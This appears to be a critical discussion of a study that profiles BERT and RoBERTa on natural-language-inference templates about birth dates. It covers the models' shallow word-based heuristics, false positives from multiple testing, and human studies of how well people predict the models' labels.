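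| Wording of the hypothesis | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan was born before Grace. | entailment | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| Harry was born after Emma. | contradiction | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Marie was born earlier than Christine. | entailment | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| Mark was born earlier than Mike. | contradiction | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Each model passes two templates and fails two. RoBERTa answers "entailment" almost every time, whatever the years are. BERT rejects nearly every hypothesis with "before" or "after" and accepts nearly every one with "earlier" or "later". Neither is comparing the years, so passing one template doesn't show that a model can. A useful profile pairs templates with opposite labels, and a model gets credit only if it passes both.

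Comparing profiles also makes false positives more likely. If two models are equally good at all 17 capabilities, and each capability is tested independently at the 5% level, there is a 58% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference. Some capabilities are also tested with very few templates. RoBERTa's lead over BERT on conditionals, 82% to 52%, is based on only two templates.

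### Can people predict what a model will do?

A profile ought to help people anticipate a model's mistakes. Tarunesh and colleagues first tested this in a pilot study with four computer science students. The students saw BERT's accuracy on various templates and guessed which of five accuracy bands it would fall into on new ones. They could spread five points over the bands, so random guessing would place one point on the correct band on average. The students placed about 1.2 there, and more detailed information didn't help. The task was hard partly because BERT's accuracy changed so much with the words in a template.

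For the main study, the researchers recruited ten participants from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in solving language puzzles. Each predicted a model's label for 125 examples, five from each of 25 templates. To help them, the screen showed five similar examples with the model's answers and highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced those answers most.

On average, the participants predicted BERT's label correctly 58.7 times out of 125 when the similar examples came from MNLI, and 61.4 times when they came from other templates in the suite. Scores varied by about 6.8 between participants, so the gain of 2.7 could easily be chance. In the second condition, any two participants gave the same prediction about 80 times. They agreed with each other more often than with BERT, so they evidently shared some wrong expectations about it.

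The paper reports that predictions were 12.5% more accurate for RoBERTa, which would be about 69 correct predictions out of 125 if the increase is relative. It concludes that RoBERTa is more predictable than BERT, which was probably true for these ten people and 25 templates. But the participants were unusually good at spotting patterns, so the result may not hold for ordinary users. Practice may also have improved their predictions for RoBERTa if they worked on it last.

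The result also doesn't separate predictability from accuracy. RoBERTa gets more of the suite right, so someone who ignored the information on the screen and always guessed the correct label would usually predict RoBERTa's answers better than BERT's. The study would need to use that person's score as a baseline to show that the participants had learned anything about how either model behaves.
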